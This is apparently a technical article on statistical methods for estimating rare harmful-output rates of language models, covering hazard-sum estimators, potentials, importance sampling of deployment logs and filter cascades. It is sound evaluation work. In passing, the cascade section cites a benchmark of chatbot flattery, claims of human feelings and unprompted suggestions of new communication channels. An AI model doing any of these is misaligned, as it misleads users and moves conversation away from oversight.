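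The proof for conditional Monte Carlo does not cover this case because it relies on splitting the outcome into two pieces whose cross term averages zero. Here the pieces are S and the surprise Y − S, and their cross term need not average zero because a surprise at one step changes the hazards that follow. A failure removes all later hazards, so answers that fail early have very different sums from answers that don't. *Filtered Monte Carlo* considers estimators in the form of a stochastic integral, which is a weighted sum of random increments, and shows that filtering reduces their variance if the weights and increments are positively correlated given the past. In SCOPE the weight is 1 until the failure and 0 afterwards, so the correlation is negative and the condition does not hold.

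The table shows how the comparison changes with the chance of failure on the prompts at risk, when many small hazards make up that chance. The underlying rate is 1 in 10,000 in every row, so counting needs a million answers for a 10% relative standard error.

| Chance of failure on each prompt at risk | Answers needed with SCOPE | Answers needed with REACH |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 103,000 | 100,000 |
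| 50% | 614,000 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 1.5 million | 900,000 |
| Nearly 100% | 2 million | 1 million |

SCOPE and counting are equally noisy at a chance of about 72%. In simulations with simple Markov chains (random processes whose next state depends only on the current one), *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* found that SCOPE became noisier than counting above about 80%. The paper also proves that REACH never has a higher variance than SCOPE.

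Doubling is the worst case for a rare failure. S² is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of each step's hazard times the total hazard from that step onwards. Given the prefix, the expected value of that total is the probability of failing from that step onwards, which cannot exceed 1. The average of S² is therefore at most 2p.

Whether SCOPE has lower variance than counting depends on how the risk is distributed among prompts, and no failure rate is low enough to guarantee it. The paper shows this with a model that usually stops at once and otherwise tosses a coin up to three times, failing at the first head. When the coin tosses are rare, SCOPE's variance is about 7% higher than that of counting, and making them even rarer does not help.

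This also makes the danger hard to spot in a small sample. Suppose half of the failures come from prompts with a 1% chance of failure at a single step, and the other half from prompts that almost always fail through many small hazards. If the second kind makes up 1 prompt in 20,000, a sample of 9,900 answers has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. The evaluator would then report about half the true rate, with an apparent relative standard error of about 14%, when the true relative standard error is about 100%, the same as for counting.

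To limit the added variance, the evaluator can add up hazards only until the running total reaches 10%. From then on, it scores the real outcome, adding 1 if the token appears. The switch depends only on the prefix, so the estimate stays unbiased. In the case where SCOPE doubled the variance, this rule raises it by only about 10%. The rule needs no continuations, and in the half-and-half case it cuts the variance by about 45%, close to the 50% cut from REACH.

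Capping S at 1 is a worse fix. According to the paper, an uncapped S is not a valid probability, but capping it can bias the estimate. In the example with 1,000 hazards of 1%, capping lowers the sums above 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average falls from 1 to about 0.63. The reported rate would be about 37% too low however many answers the evaluator used. A hospital might want to cap the score because a doctor may read it as one patient's risk, but an evaluator who reports only the average has no reason to cap it.

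### Results on hospital records

The published test of SCOPE and REACH used health records, not harmful text. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* turned hospital stays into sequences of medical events and trained a model of about a billion parameters to continue them. The model generated up to 100 possible futures per patient from the first 24 hours of each stay. The study covered 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV, a public set of hospital records, and 10 of those outcomes in University of Chicago records.

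Plain counting scored each patient by the share of futures that contained the event. The study measured ranking quality as the chance that a patient who had the event scored higher than one who did not. It then compared how many generated tokens each method needed to come within 0.01 of the ranking quality that counting achieved with all 100 futures.

| | MIMIC-IV | University of Chicago |
|---|---|---|
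| Median saving in tokens, SCOPE | 2.5× | 3.2× |
| Median saving in tokens, REACH | 2.7× | 3.4× |
| Profound hypokalemia (very low potassium), SCOPE | 85× | 75× |
| Profound hypokalemia, REACH | 83× | 73× |
| Mechanical ventilation, SCOPE | 0.9× | 0.8× |
| Mechanical ventilation, REACH | 1.3× | 1.1× |

For the potassium outcome in MIMIC-IV, counting needed about 51,000 tokens per patient, while SCOPE needed about 600. Only a few rare outcomes had savings this large. For mechanical ventilation, SCOPE needed more tokens than counting, and for admission to intensive care in MIMIC-IV, neither method saved anything. A simple model based on an outcome's frequency and spontaneity explained over 93% of the variation in the savings.

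The choice between the two methods depended on how many outcomes the hospital wanted to track. SCOPE needed hardly any more computation as outcomes were added, because it used the same set of futures for all of them. REACH needed more with each outcome, and for all 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV it used slightly more computation than counting did. The study suggests using SCOPE by default and REACH for the few outcomes that matter most. The same division would suit an evaluator tracking dozens of forbidden tool calls, two or three of which are serious.

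The savings probably don't carry over to a harmful-output rate. Plain counting is particularly bad at ranking patients, because 100 futures give scores in steps of 1% and most patients tie at zero. By the paper's calculation, if an event has a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a patient at ten times the average risk would outrank an average patient only 9% of the time. SCOPE and REACH break these ties, but an evaluator who wants one rate for all traffic doesn't need a ranking. The relevant figure is then the variance of the average, which the hospital experiment did not measure.

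### Scoring every prefix

SCOPE adds nothing until the forbidden token is a possible next token, even if the danger becomes visible much earlier. The potential estimator in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* can use that earlier information through a potential, a function φ that gives every prefix a number. The most useful φ is a guess at the probability that the answer will turn out harmful, but the method accepts any function.

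Let f be the grade of the finished answer, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. We can write it as the score of the prompt plus all the changes in the score along the way:

f = φ(prompt) + change at step 1 + change at step 2 + … + final change from the last score to f

The evaluator then replaces each change with its expected value over all possible next tokens:

expected change = (average of φ after the next token, weighted by the model's probabilities) − φ now

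Suppose φ is 2% at some point in an answer. The model has a 10% chance of choosing a token that raises φ to 11% and a 90% chance of choosing one that lowers it to 1%. The average after the next token is 2%, so the expected change is zero and this step adds nothing, whichever token the model chose. If the average were 2.5%, the step would add half a percentage point. Each step adds the expected change in φ, which corrects for the amount by which φ was predictably wrong.

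The estimator is unbiased for any φ chosen in advance because, as in SCOPE, replacing a change with its expected value given the prefix doesn't alter its average. SCOPE is the special case in which φ is 0 before the forbidden token appears and 1 afterwards.

Ideally, φ is the true probability of harm given the prefix. The expected change in that probability is zero at every step, so the estimate from each answer equals the probability of harm given its prompt. Knowing the true probability would therefore remove all the variance from the model's sampling.

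Computing the expected change can take a lot of compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 500 tokens, a predictor that had to read each possible next token at every step would run 50 million times for a single answer. The practical choices of φ are therefore ones that simple arithmetic can update, such as a running count of certain words.

The formula also requires, for each step, the grade the answer would receive if it ended there. To avoid running the grader at every step, an evaluator can use a guess, g, in place of these grades and then add f − g for the finished answer. This keeps the estimate unbiased and requires only one real grade per answer.

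### Control variates and a mistaken guarantee

A poor choice of φ can make the estimate noisier than counting, just as SCOPE can. The usual protection is a control variate, which is a random quantity with a known average that the evaluator subtracts to cancel noise. Here the control variate is D, the difference between the outcome and the potential estimator's score for the same answer. Both have the same average, so D averages zero, and the evaluator can subtract any fixed multiple of it without causing bias:

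score = Y − αD

Setting α to 0 gives plain counting, and setting it to 1 gives the potential estimator. The variance is lowest at α = Cov(Y, D)/Var(D), where the covariance Cov(Y, D) measures how much Y and D vary together. At this α, the variance is never higher than that of plain counting.

In the example where SCOPE doubled the variance, the best α is zero, so the evaluator should just count. In the half-and-half example, the best α is 0.5, which lowers the variance by 25%. The rule that switches to counting once the hazards reach 10% lowers it further because it treats the two kinds of prompt differently, while α is the same for the whole log.

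Even specialists can overlook the need for this protection. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) applies the step-by-step idea to the KL divergence, which measures how much one model's distribution over texts differs from another's. The plain method samples texts from the first model and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. This logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the paper replaces each token's term with its exact expected value given the prefix. It also states a theorem that the resulting estimate never has a higher variance than the plain method's.

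*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, which shares two of its authors with that paper, gives a counterexample with two-token texts:

| Text | Probability under the first model | Probability under the second model |
|---|---|---|
| ax | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| bx | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| bz | 0 | 1/2 |

The first model produces only ax and bx, and both are twice as likely under it as under the second model. The plain method therefore returns log 2, about 0.69, every time, so it has no variance. The step-by-step method returns about 0.14 for ax and 1.24 for bx. These average 0.69, so the method is still unbiased, but unlike the plain method, it has variance.

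In the plain method, the first token's term is higher for ax than for bx, and the second token's term exactly offsets this difference. Averaging the first term removes its difference but leaves the second term's, so the two no longer cancel. Amini and colleagues miss this in their proof because they use an independent copy of the text for each step and later treat the copies as a single text, which discards the relation between steps.

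The step-by-step method still reduced the variance in all eight pairings of models and answer lengths tested. But its variance was higher than the plain method's on 1.5% of the 4,096 prompts, and on 12.3% of the prompts for one model, Tülu-3. On the prompts where it did worse, its median variance was 13% above that of the plain method. Fitting α brought the median down to 3% below the plain method's.

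### From exact strings to learned scores

The gains from a potential depend mostly on how well φ predicts the result. The large savings reported earlier for exact strings in GPT-2's output come from a φ that is almost ideal for the task. Every position in every sampled text contributes information about the target, even if the target never appears. The savings were largest for the rarest targets. The median compute needed was 0.15% of what counting needed for strings with a frequency between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, and 71% for the most common strings. Counting found none of the targets of seven or more tokens in 4 million samples, while the potential estimator gave an estimate for all of them.

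The same study tried a simpler φ that counts only completed occurrences, so the estimator averages only over the token that completes the target. For single words, this reduced the variance by less than 1%, because little uncertainty is left by the time a word is almost complete. An evaluator tracking a tool name that spans several tokens should therefore compute its probability before the first token and not just before the last.

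A test on watermarks comes closer to a rule for detecting harm. The watermark slightly favours a different half of the vocabulary at each step, and a detector flags a text that contains enough favoured tokens. The study set φ to the probability that the remaining tokens would include enough favoured ones to trigger the detector, assuming each was favoured independently with the same probability. This rough approximation reduced the variance by a median of 36%, and by 44% where the probability of detection was between 0.1% and 50%. A rule that flags answers with at least five words from a banned list has the same structure.

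Learned scores did less well, giving a 12% reduction in the readability test described earlier, compared with about 99% for strings. The predictors were trained on counts of characters, words and sentences in unfinished stories. Averaging over the final token alone, with no learning, had already given an 8% reduction.

Part of the gap exists because the baseline was an importance sampling method that already oversampled unusual stories, which left less noise to remove. But readability also builds up over 100 tokens, and simple counts early in a story are weak predictors of its final readability. Harm in a whole answer seems more like readability than like the presence of an exact string. It may be obvious that a prompt requests weapon instructions, but it's often hard to tell from the prompt whether the model will comply.

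None of these experiments used a safety log. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* gives the probability of a harmful output as one motivation for its method but does not estimate it, and the work on SCOPE uses only patient records. The estimates should be unbiased for harmful text too, but it is not yet known how much variance they would remove.

### Keeping a learned score from biasing the estimate

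The proof that any φ gives an unbiased estimate assumes that φ does not depend on the answers it scores. Training a predictor on those same answers breaks this assumption and can badly bias the estimate. Suppose a predictor memorises one harmful answer of 100 tokens, giving a score of 1 to every prefix of it and 0 to everything else. If the model had an 80% chance of choosing each token, the average score after the next token is 0.8 at every step, so each step contributes 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The answer's total is 1 − 20 = −19, even though its outcome was 1. If φ were fixed in advance, other possible answers to the same prompt would balance this out. They don't here, because the predictor memorised this answer as a result of it being in the sample.

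Cross-fitting avoids the problem while still using all the data. With five groups, it works as follows:

1. Split the answers at random into five groups of equal size.
2. Set one group aside and train the predictor on the other four.
3. Use that predictor to compute the potential estimator's scores for the group set aside.
4. Repeat for each group and average the five results.

Each answer is now scored by a predictor that was not trained on it, so each group's estimate is unbiased, and so is their average. If the evaluator fits α to the data, that fit must also exclude the group set aside. An evaluator who tries several predictors and keeps the best must choose it without using that group either, usually by splitting the other four groups again. In the readability test, choosing among four candidates this way worked almost as well as using the best single one.

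In a deployment log, answers to the same user should stay in the same group. Otherwise a predictor could train on one failure and then score a near-copy of it from the same user, which would bring back part of the bias.

Cross-fitting doesn't help when failures are scarce. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 200,000 answers contains about 20 failures, which leaves about 16 to train on in each round. A predictor φ trained on so few will probably be poor and remove little variance. The evaluator can instead train φ on an older log or on answers to deliberately provocative prompts. Failures may be much more common in such data than in real traffic, but the difference affects only how much variance φ removes. If the evaluator fixes φ before drawing the sample, it causes no bias and needs no cross-fitting.

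## Choosing which log entries to label

When a deployment log holds far more answers than evaluators can grade, they have to choose which entries to label. A lightweight classifier, such as a small model that scores every conversation for signs of harm, can guide the choice without biasing the estimate, as long as every entry has some chance of being selected.

The methods here estimate the number of failures in one particular log, and dividing by the number of entries gives the realised rate.

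### Why labelling only flagged entries undercounts

Suppose a log has 10 million conversations, 1,000 of which contain a failure, and the evaluator has a budget of 10,000 labels. A classifier flags 20,000 conversations, including 900 of those with failures. A real evaluator would not know either failure count, but fixing both lets us calculate how well each design works.

Even if the evaluator could afford to label all 20,000 flagged conversations, they would find 900 failures, or 0.9 per 10,000 conversations, when the true rate is 1 per 10,000. The estimate is only 10% too low because this classifier catches 90% of failures, and the evaluator can't learn that percentage from labels on flagged conversations alone. If the next version of the model fails in an unfamiliar style and the classifier catches only 45% of failures, the count will halve even though users see as many failures as before.

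Averaging these labels instead would overstate the rate 450-fold, because 4.5% of the flagged conversations contain a failure.

### Known inclusion probabilities

The repair is to give each entry a known, non-zero inclusion probability π and to weight each labelled failure by 1/π. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated failures = sum of 1/π over the labelled entries that failed

Each labelled failure has weight 1/π, where π is the entry's probability of selection, so a failure with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50. The estimator is unbiased because a failed entry adds 1/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. Labelling only flagged entries undercounts failures because unflagged entries have π = 0 and never add anything. If every entry has a nonzero chance of selection, a poor classifier may make the estimate very noisy but won't bias it.

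In practice:

1. Score every entry in the log and set its π from the score.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry, and select the entry if the number is below π.
3. Label the selected entries and add up 1/π for the failures.
4. Divide by the number of entries in the log.

The evaluator should save π when selecting each entry, because recomputing it later with an updated classifier would give the wrong weights. Entries that the classifier failed to score also need a positive π.

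When selections are independent, each failure adds 1/π − 1 to the variance of the estimated failure count, where π is its inclusion probability, and entries that did not fail add nothing. Suppose 10 million conversations include 1,000 failures, and every conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. Each failure then adds 999, so the standard deviation is about 1,000 failures, a relative standard error of 100%. A single failure with an inclusion probability of one in a million would produce about the same standard deviation.

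This formula does not require the failures to be independent, because the log is fixed and only the selection of entries is random. Twenty failures from one persistent user therefore cause no special difficulty in estimating the realised rate, though they still matter when estimating the underlying rate.

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator also estimates the number of failures in the log, but from a sample drawn one entry at a time, with replacement. Each draw selects entry i with probability qᵢ, and these probabilities sum to 1. A draw scores 1/qᵢ if the entry failed and 0 if it did not, and the estimate is the average score over all draws. Each draw's score is an unbiased estimate because every failure contributes qᵢ × 1/qᵢ = 1 to the expected score. The draws are independent, so the standard error can be calculated directly from the spread of their scores. An entry drawn more than once is counted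 each time but needs only one label.

### Dividing the log into strata

The simplest way to use a classifier is to sort the log into a few groups, known as strata, and to label a random sample of fixed size from each. If stratum h has Nₕ entries and the evaluator labels nₕ of them, then

estimated failures = sum over strata of Nₕ × (failures found in h ÷ nₕ)

Let Nₕ be the number of log entries in stratum h, nₕ the number labeled, and pₕ the failure rate. For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is lowest when nₕ is proportional to Nₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), a rule called Neyman allocation. It assigns more labels to strata that are larger or whose labels are harder to predict because pₕ is closer to 1/2.

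With two strata, flagged and unflagged, the rule assigns about 1,160 labels to the 20,000 flagged conversations and 8,840 to the other 9.98 million. The relative standard error falls from 100% to about 36%. Simple random sampling would need about 78,000 labels for the same precision.

The unflagged conversations get 88% of the labels, even though failures are rarest there, because the 100 misses (failures that the classifier did not flag) cause 89% of the variance. Each miss has only a 1 in 1,129 chance of selection, while the flagged stratum already produces about 52 failures from its 1,160 labels, which is plenty. Even if the evaluator knew the exact number of failures among the flagged conversations and used all 10,000 labels on the rest, the relative standard error would still be 32%.

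A better way to reduce the error is to look for the misses with a looser threshold. Suppose the 200,000 conversations with the next highest scores contain 95 of the 100 misses. Only about 1 in 2,100 of these conversations is a failure, which is too few for deciding which users to warn, but making the group a third stratum cuts the relative standard error to about 15%. Simple random sampling would need about 416,000 labels to match that.

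| Stratum | Conversations | Failures | Labels | Failures found, on average | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 900 | 2,675 | 120 | 24% |
| Middle | 200,000 | 95 | 2,812 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Rest | 9,780,000 | 5 | 4,513 | 0.002 | 47% |

The five failures in the last row are half a percent of the total but cause almost half of the remaining variance. Chance variation in traffic adds little by comparison. With it included, the relative standard error for the underlying rate is about 15.5%.

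The 15% can also mislead because the estimates do not follow a bell curve. In all but about 1 sample in 430, the evaluator finds no failure in the rest of the log, and the estimate averages 995 with a relative standard error of about 11%. In the remaining sample, one labelled conversation counts as about 2,170 failures, and the estimate roughly triples. The problem is worse with only two strata. About 11 times out of 12, the evaluator finds no misses, reports an estimate near 900 and calculates a relative standard error of 13%, because the usual formula assigns zero variance to a stratum with no observed failures. Such a stratum needs an upper bound instead.

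Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to measure, so in practice the evaluator guesses them from an older log or a small pilot sample. The guesses can be rough, since even splitting the labels equally among the three strata gives a relative standard error of 16%, hardly worse than the optimum. Allocating labels in proportion to stratum size is a poor choice because it assigns 20 labels to the flagged conversations and 9,780 to the rest, which leaves the error at 98%.

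An evaluator who selected entries independently can also sort them into strata afterwards. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) shows that the importance-weighted estimate divides the failures found in each stratum by the expected number of sampled entries, while the post-stratified estimate divides by the actual number. Post-stratification therefore removes the noise caused by random variation in each stratum's sample size. It reduces a stratum's contribution to the variance by a fraction equal to the stratum's failure rate, which is 4.5% for the flagged conversations here and practically zero for the others. The reduction would be large for a stratum in which most entries are failures.

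### Why the best rate follows the square root

With a score for every entry, the evaluator can set each π separately instead of using three groups. Let pᵢ be the probability that entry i is a failure, given its score. The expected variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is the sum of pᵢ/πᵢ minus a constant. Raising πᵢ by a tiny amount lowers this sum by pᵢ/πᵢ² times that amount. If this gain were larger for one entry than for another, the evaluator could reduce the variance by shifting some selection probability to the entry with the larger gain. The gains are therefore equal at the optimum, so πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ, up to a maximum of 1. An entry that is 100 times as likely to be a failure is 10 times as likely to be selected.

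When entries take different amounts of time to grade, the best πᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ/cᵢ), where cᵢ is the grading time for entry i. A conversation that takes four times as long to grade as another with the same pᵢ is therefore half as likely to be chosen.

Sampling in proportion to p itself is no more precise than uniform sampling. Each term pᵢ/πᵢ is then the same for every entry, and the sum exactly equals its value under uniform sampling. In the three-stratum example, this rule assigns 9,000 labels to the flagged conversations, 950 to the middle and 50 to the rest. The sample would contain about 405 failures, compared with 1 in a simple random sample, but the relative standard error would still be 100%. Nearly all of that error comes from the five failures in the rest of the log, each of which has a weight of almost 200,000.

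The number of failures in a weighted sample is a poor guide to the precision of the estimate. Plain counting needs 100 failures for a 10% error, but 100 are enough in a weighted sample only when all the weights are equal.

### Correcting the sum of the scores

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate uses the classifier only to select entries. The difference estimator also uses the scores of the entries that nobody labels. It adds up the cheap scores over the whole log, then corrects the total with the labels:

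estimated failures = sum of s over all entries + sum of (y − s)/π over the labelled entries

Here s is an entry's score, and y is 1 if the entry failed and 0 otherwise. If the classifier gives each of the 10 million conversations a score of 0.02%, the first sum is 2,000, twice the true number of failures, and the second sum averages −1,000. The estimate is unbiased for any scores fixed before labelling, because each entry's correction averages y − s. If the evaluator trains the classifier on the same labels, they need to use cross-fitting.

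Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this estimator with a sampling rule that favours entries where the classifier is uncertain. If every entry has the same π, it becomes prediction-powered inference, a method that supplements a small random set of labels with a model's predictions on a large unlabelled set. For a log of n entries, they give the variance of the estimated underlying rate as

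(1/n) × (variance of y + average of (y − s)²(1/π − 1))

The first term is the chance variation in traffic, and the second is the error from labelling only some of the log.

The second term is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected value of (y − s)², as *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) also notes. If the score is calibrated, so that s equals the true probability p, that expected value is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes/no outcome. The best π is then proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead of √p.

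The two rules, √p and √(p(1 − p)), give nearly the same weights when p is small, differing by about half a percent at p = 1%. At p = 99%, √(p(1 − p)) gives an entry a tenth of the weight that √p does. Under weighted counting, a near-certain failure adds nothing to the estimate unless someone labels it, whereas under score correction the sum of scores already includes 0.99 of it, so labelling it adds little. Stratified sampling follows √(p(1 − p)) for a similar reason, since it effectively uses each stratum's observed failure rate as the score of its unlabelled entries.

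For rare failures, the correction alone reduces the error very little. If the scores are the failure rates of the three strata and the 10,000 labels are a uniform random sample, the relative standard error is 98%. The scores predict the total well on average, but they predict individual failures poorly, since a conversation that fails may have a score of only 4.5%. Choosing better which conversations to label reduces the error much more.

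### Protecting against bad scores

Zrnic and Candès report that their method can save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need, in experiments on opinion surveys, census records and proteins. For yes/no labels, they suggest sampling in proportion to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the classifier's score. This is highest where the classifier is least sure. The rule is a poor fit for rare failures. If all the scores are below one half, it samples in proportion to p. The classifier's best guess for every entry is also "no failure", so the correction has no effect, and the variance is the same as for uniform sampling.

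Inaccurate scores can make the estimate worse than uniform sampling would. Li and colleagues show this with a Pew survey taken after a US election. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rating from a limited number of responses, and deliberately trained the predictor on a small dataset so that its uncertainty scores would be poor. Sampling by those scores gave a noisier estimate than sampling people uniformly, because the predictor made large errors on some people who had a very low chance of being selected.

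To address this, they mix the score-based rule with uniform sampling. A linear mixture takes a weighted average of the two inclusion probabilities, and a geometric mixture multiplies powers of them. They estimate the variance for each possible mixture, allow for a range of errors in those estimates, and pick the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance. On the survey data, this method beat both uniform sampling and the original rule.

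In the 10-million-conversation example, choosing entries with probability proportional to p gives a relative standard error of 100%. Replacing half of those labels with a uniform sample lowers it to 21%. The geometric mixture halfway between p and a constant lowers it further, because it samples exactly in proportion to √p.

Li and colleagues prove that their automatic choice of mixture does at least as well as either sampling method alone, but only in large samples and with good estimates of the classifier's errors. It is harder to trust here, because an evaluator who expects to find 0.002 failures in the rest of the log has almost no data on how often the classifier errs there. Reserving a fixed share of the labels for a uniform sample seems safer. If that share is half, every conversation has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection, and the variance is at most twice that of uniform sampling,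 however bad the scores are.

### A production system for policy-violating content

Social media companies have a similar measurement problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that went to content violating a given policy, so a harmful image seen a million times counts a million times as much as one seen once.

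Each piece of content gets a sampling weight of

C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is its number of views that day and s is a risk score from the company's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and both equal 1 in production. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero even for content with a negligible score. Content without a score gets a substitute value, for example the day's median, so that new material stays in the sample.

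The system draws the sample in one pass. It gives each item a random key, −log(U)/weight, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the items with the smallest keys. A language model then labels these items. The system estimates prevalence by dividing the weighted views of violating items by the weighted views of all sampled items, which is a ratio form of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. It can use the same sample for every breakdown, such as by country or content age, because it stores each item's views in each segment.

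Compared with sampling by views alone, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. This is good evidence that the scores find violations, but weaker evidence that they make the rate estimate more precise, since a sample with many violations can still give a noisy estimate. The company keeps its absolute rates confidential, and Dobi and colleagues do not report how much narrower the production intervals became.

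Their simulation is more informative on this point. It uses 300,000 items with a 0.5% violation rate, 10,000 labels per sample and 500 repetitions:

| Exponent γ on the risk score | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 2 | not stated | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

Moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 saves about 70% of the labels. At γ = 4, one sampled item in five is a violation, but the interval is wider than without a risk score. The square-root rule explains most of this. In the simulated data, the odds of a violation rise with the 4.5th power of s/(1 − s), so √p rises with roughly the power 2.25 at low scores. Setting γ = 2 is therefore close to the rule, while γ = 4 is close to sampling in proportion to p. The ratio estimator also adds noise at γ = 4, because a few harmless items with huge weights make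 its denominator unstable. An evaluator with a deployment log can avoid this instability by dividing by the number of log entries, which is known exactly.

The simulation also tested an outdated classifier. As the scores became worse at separating violations from harmless items, the bias stayed below 0.3%, but the intervals widened by 27% and then by 63%. The effective sample size, a common warning sign that measures how evenly the weights are spread, hardly changed, even though the number of violations in the sample fell by more than half. Dobi and colleagues therefore monitor both. Whenever they update the risk model, they also run the estimate with the old and new scores and check that the results agree within sampling error.

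In production, a few heavily viewed violations can also dominate a day's estimate, so the system reports how much each item contributes and sends the most influential ones to experts. In many policy areas, labelling mistakes and shifts in topics caused more of the day-to-day change than sampling error did, and more labels do not help with those two problems.

### Filter cascades

Many studies of chat logs look for rare behaviour with a filter cascade, in which a cheap model discards most of the log and increasingly capable models check what remains. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, use one to build a benchmark of socially harmful chatbot behaviour, such as flattery or claiming to have human feelings. They start from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and judge the first message and reply of each:

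| Stage | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Public WildChat conversations | about 3.2 million |
| English only, duplicates removed | 1,442,077 |
| Casual conversation, according to Qwen3-VL-8B | 560,969 |
| Violation, according to Qwen3-VL-8B, then GPT-4o-mini, then Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,047 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 368 |
| Manual review | 322 |

A cascade like this is a sensible way to collect examples, and Huang and colleagues do not present the 1,047 candidates as a measured violation rate. But a reader could easily mistake them for one and conclude that about 0.19% of casual openings drew a violation.

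That conclusion requires knowing how many violations the filters discarded, and the study reports no random sample of rejected conversations to estimate this. It reuses rejected entries only as material for rewritten prompts, and only those on which GPT-4o-mini's two checks disagreed. Human annotators agreed with the final judge in 86.7% of comparisons, but they labelled responses to prompts already in the benchmark, so this figure does not measure how many violations the earlier filters missed.

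Even a low miss rate would matter. If 1 in 1,000 of the roughly 560,000 rejected casual conversations contained a violation, about 560 misses would raise the total by more than half. Labelling 3,000 random rejects and finding no violations would not quite rule out a rate that high.

Two decisions in the study depend on the filters missing very few violations. Huang and colleagues dropped one of the ten design code requirements that the cascade could check because no violations of it remained after filtering. That requirement barred chatbots from suggesting new communication channels unless asked. They also built a second dataset from conversations that go wrong only after a clean opening, and treated an opening as clean if the cascade had not confirmed a violation in it. An opening with a violation that the filters missed would therefore count as clean.

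A random audit of the rejects would turn such a cascade into an estimator. The evaluator sends a known fraction of the entries rejected at each stage straight to the final judge, and weights any violation found by the inverse of that fraction. The counts from the second dataset suggest that this is practical. Nine filters checked 6,406 later turns, or about 57,700 combinations of a turn and a requirement. They passed 2,496 of these to GPT-4o-mini, which passed 460 to Claude Opus 4.6. Auditing all 2,036 combinations that GPT-4o-mini rejected and 1 in 20 of those the first filters rejected would take about 4,800 extra calls to the final judge. Each violation found among the first filters' rejects would count as 20.

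This audit would still omit the turns that the casual-conversation filter removed, so its estimated rate would apply only to turns the filter classified as casual conversation. It would also omit conversations flagged as toxic, which have an inclusion probability of zero because the public WildChat release excludes them.

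## Regenerating answers to logged prompts

To predict how often an unreleased model will fail, an evaluator has it answer logged prompts and grades the results. Labelling the logged answers measures only the deployed model's failure rate, because the log contains none of the new model's answers.

Fresh answers also help evaluators study the current model. Conditional Monte Carlo requires each prompt's probability of failure. Evaluators who can't compute this probability can estimate it by generating several answers to the prompt.

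### How many answers per prompt

Suppose an evaluator samples m prompts, generates k answers to each and reports the share of all mk answers that fail. By the law of total variance, the variance of a single answer's score is σ²between, the variance of the failure probability V between prompts, plus σ²within, the average of V(1 − V). Averaging k answers per prompt divides only the second part by k, so the variance of the estimate is

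(σ²between + σ²within/k)/m

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed k.

Let c₀ be the cost of obtaining and preparing a prompt, and c₁ the cost of generating and grading an answer. The total cost is m(c₀ + c₁k). Multiplying this by the variance cancels m and leaves

c₀σ²between + c₁σ²within + c₁kσ²between + c₀σ²within/k

Only the last two terms depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and their sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives

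k = √(c₀σ²within/(c₁σ²between))

In the earlier example where 1% of prompts have a 1% chance of failure, σ²within is 100 times σ²between. If a prompt costs as much as an answer, the best k is 10. The table shows what is needed to reach a 10% relative standard error, with the cost of one answer as the unit of cost.

| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Answers | Total cost if a prompt costs as much as an answer |
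|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| 3 | 340,000 | 1.02 million | 1.36 million |
| 10 | 109,000 | 1.09 million | 1.20 million |
| 30 | 43,000 | 1.29 million | 1.33 million |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1.98 million | 2 million |

If new prompts take no resources to obtain, generating one answer per prompt (k = 1) requires the fewest answers for a given precision, because a second answer to an old prompt is never more informative than an answer to a new one.

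For rare failures, k is roughly √(c₀(1 − r)/(c₁r)), where r is the chance that a prompt that failed once would fail again. When c₀ = c₁, k is about 3 if r is 10%, and 1 if r is 50% or more.

Miller recommends generating several answers per question for benchmarks, where questions are often scarce. Prompts are plentiful in a large log, so it is usually better to generate one answer for each of more prompts. Several answers per prompt can still make sense when a conversation is so long that processing it takes more compute than generating an answer, because serving software can often process the conversation once and reuse the result. They can also help when an evaluator runs out of prompts. With 10,000 prompts from the population above, the relative standard error is 100% with one answer each and 14% with 100 answers each, but no number of answers brings it much below 10%.

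Financial risk modelling uses the same two-level design. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) describes outer scenarios, each with a number of inner replications, and counts only the replications towards the budget. Extra scenarios therefore don't use up the budget, but the method still runs many replications on each one because it applies a risk function to each scenario's average, and one replication gives a poor estimate of that average. An evaluator estimating the share of prompts with a failure probability above 1% likewise needs many answers per prompt, although one per prompt is enough to estimate the overall failure rate.

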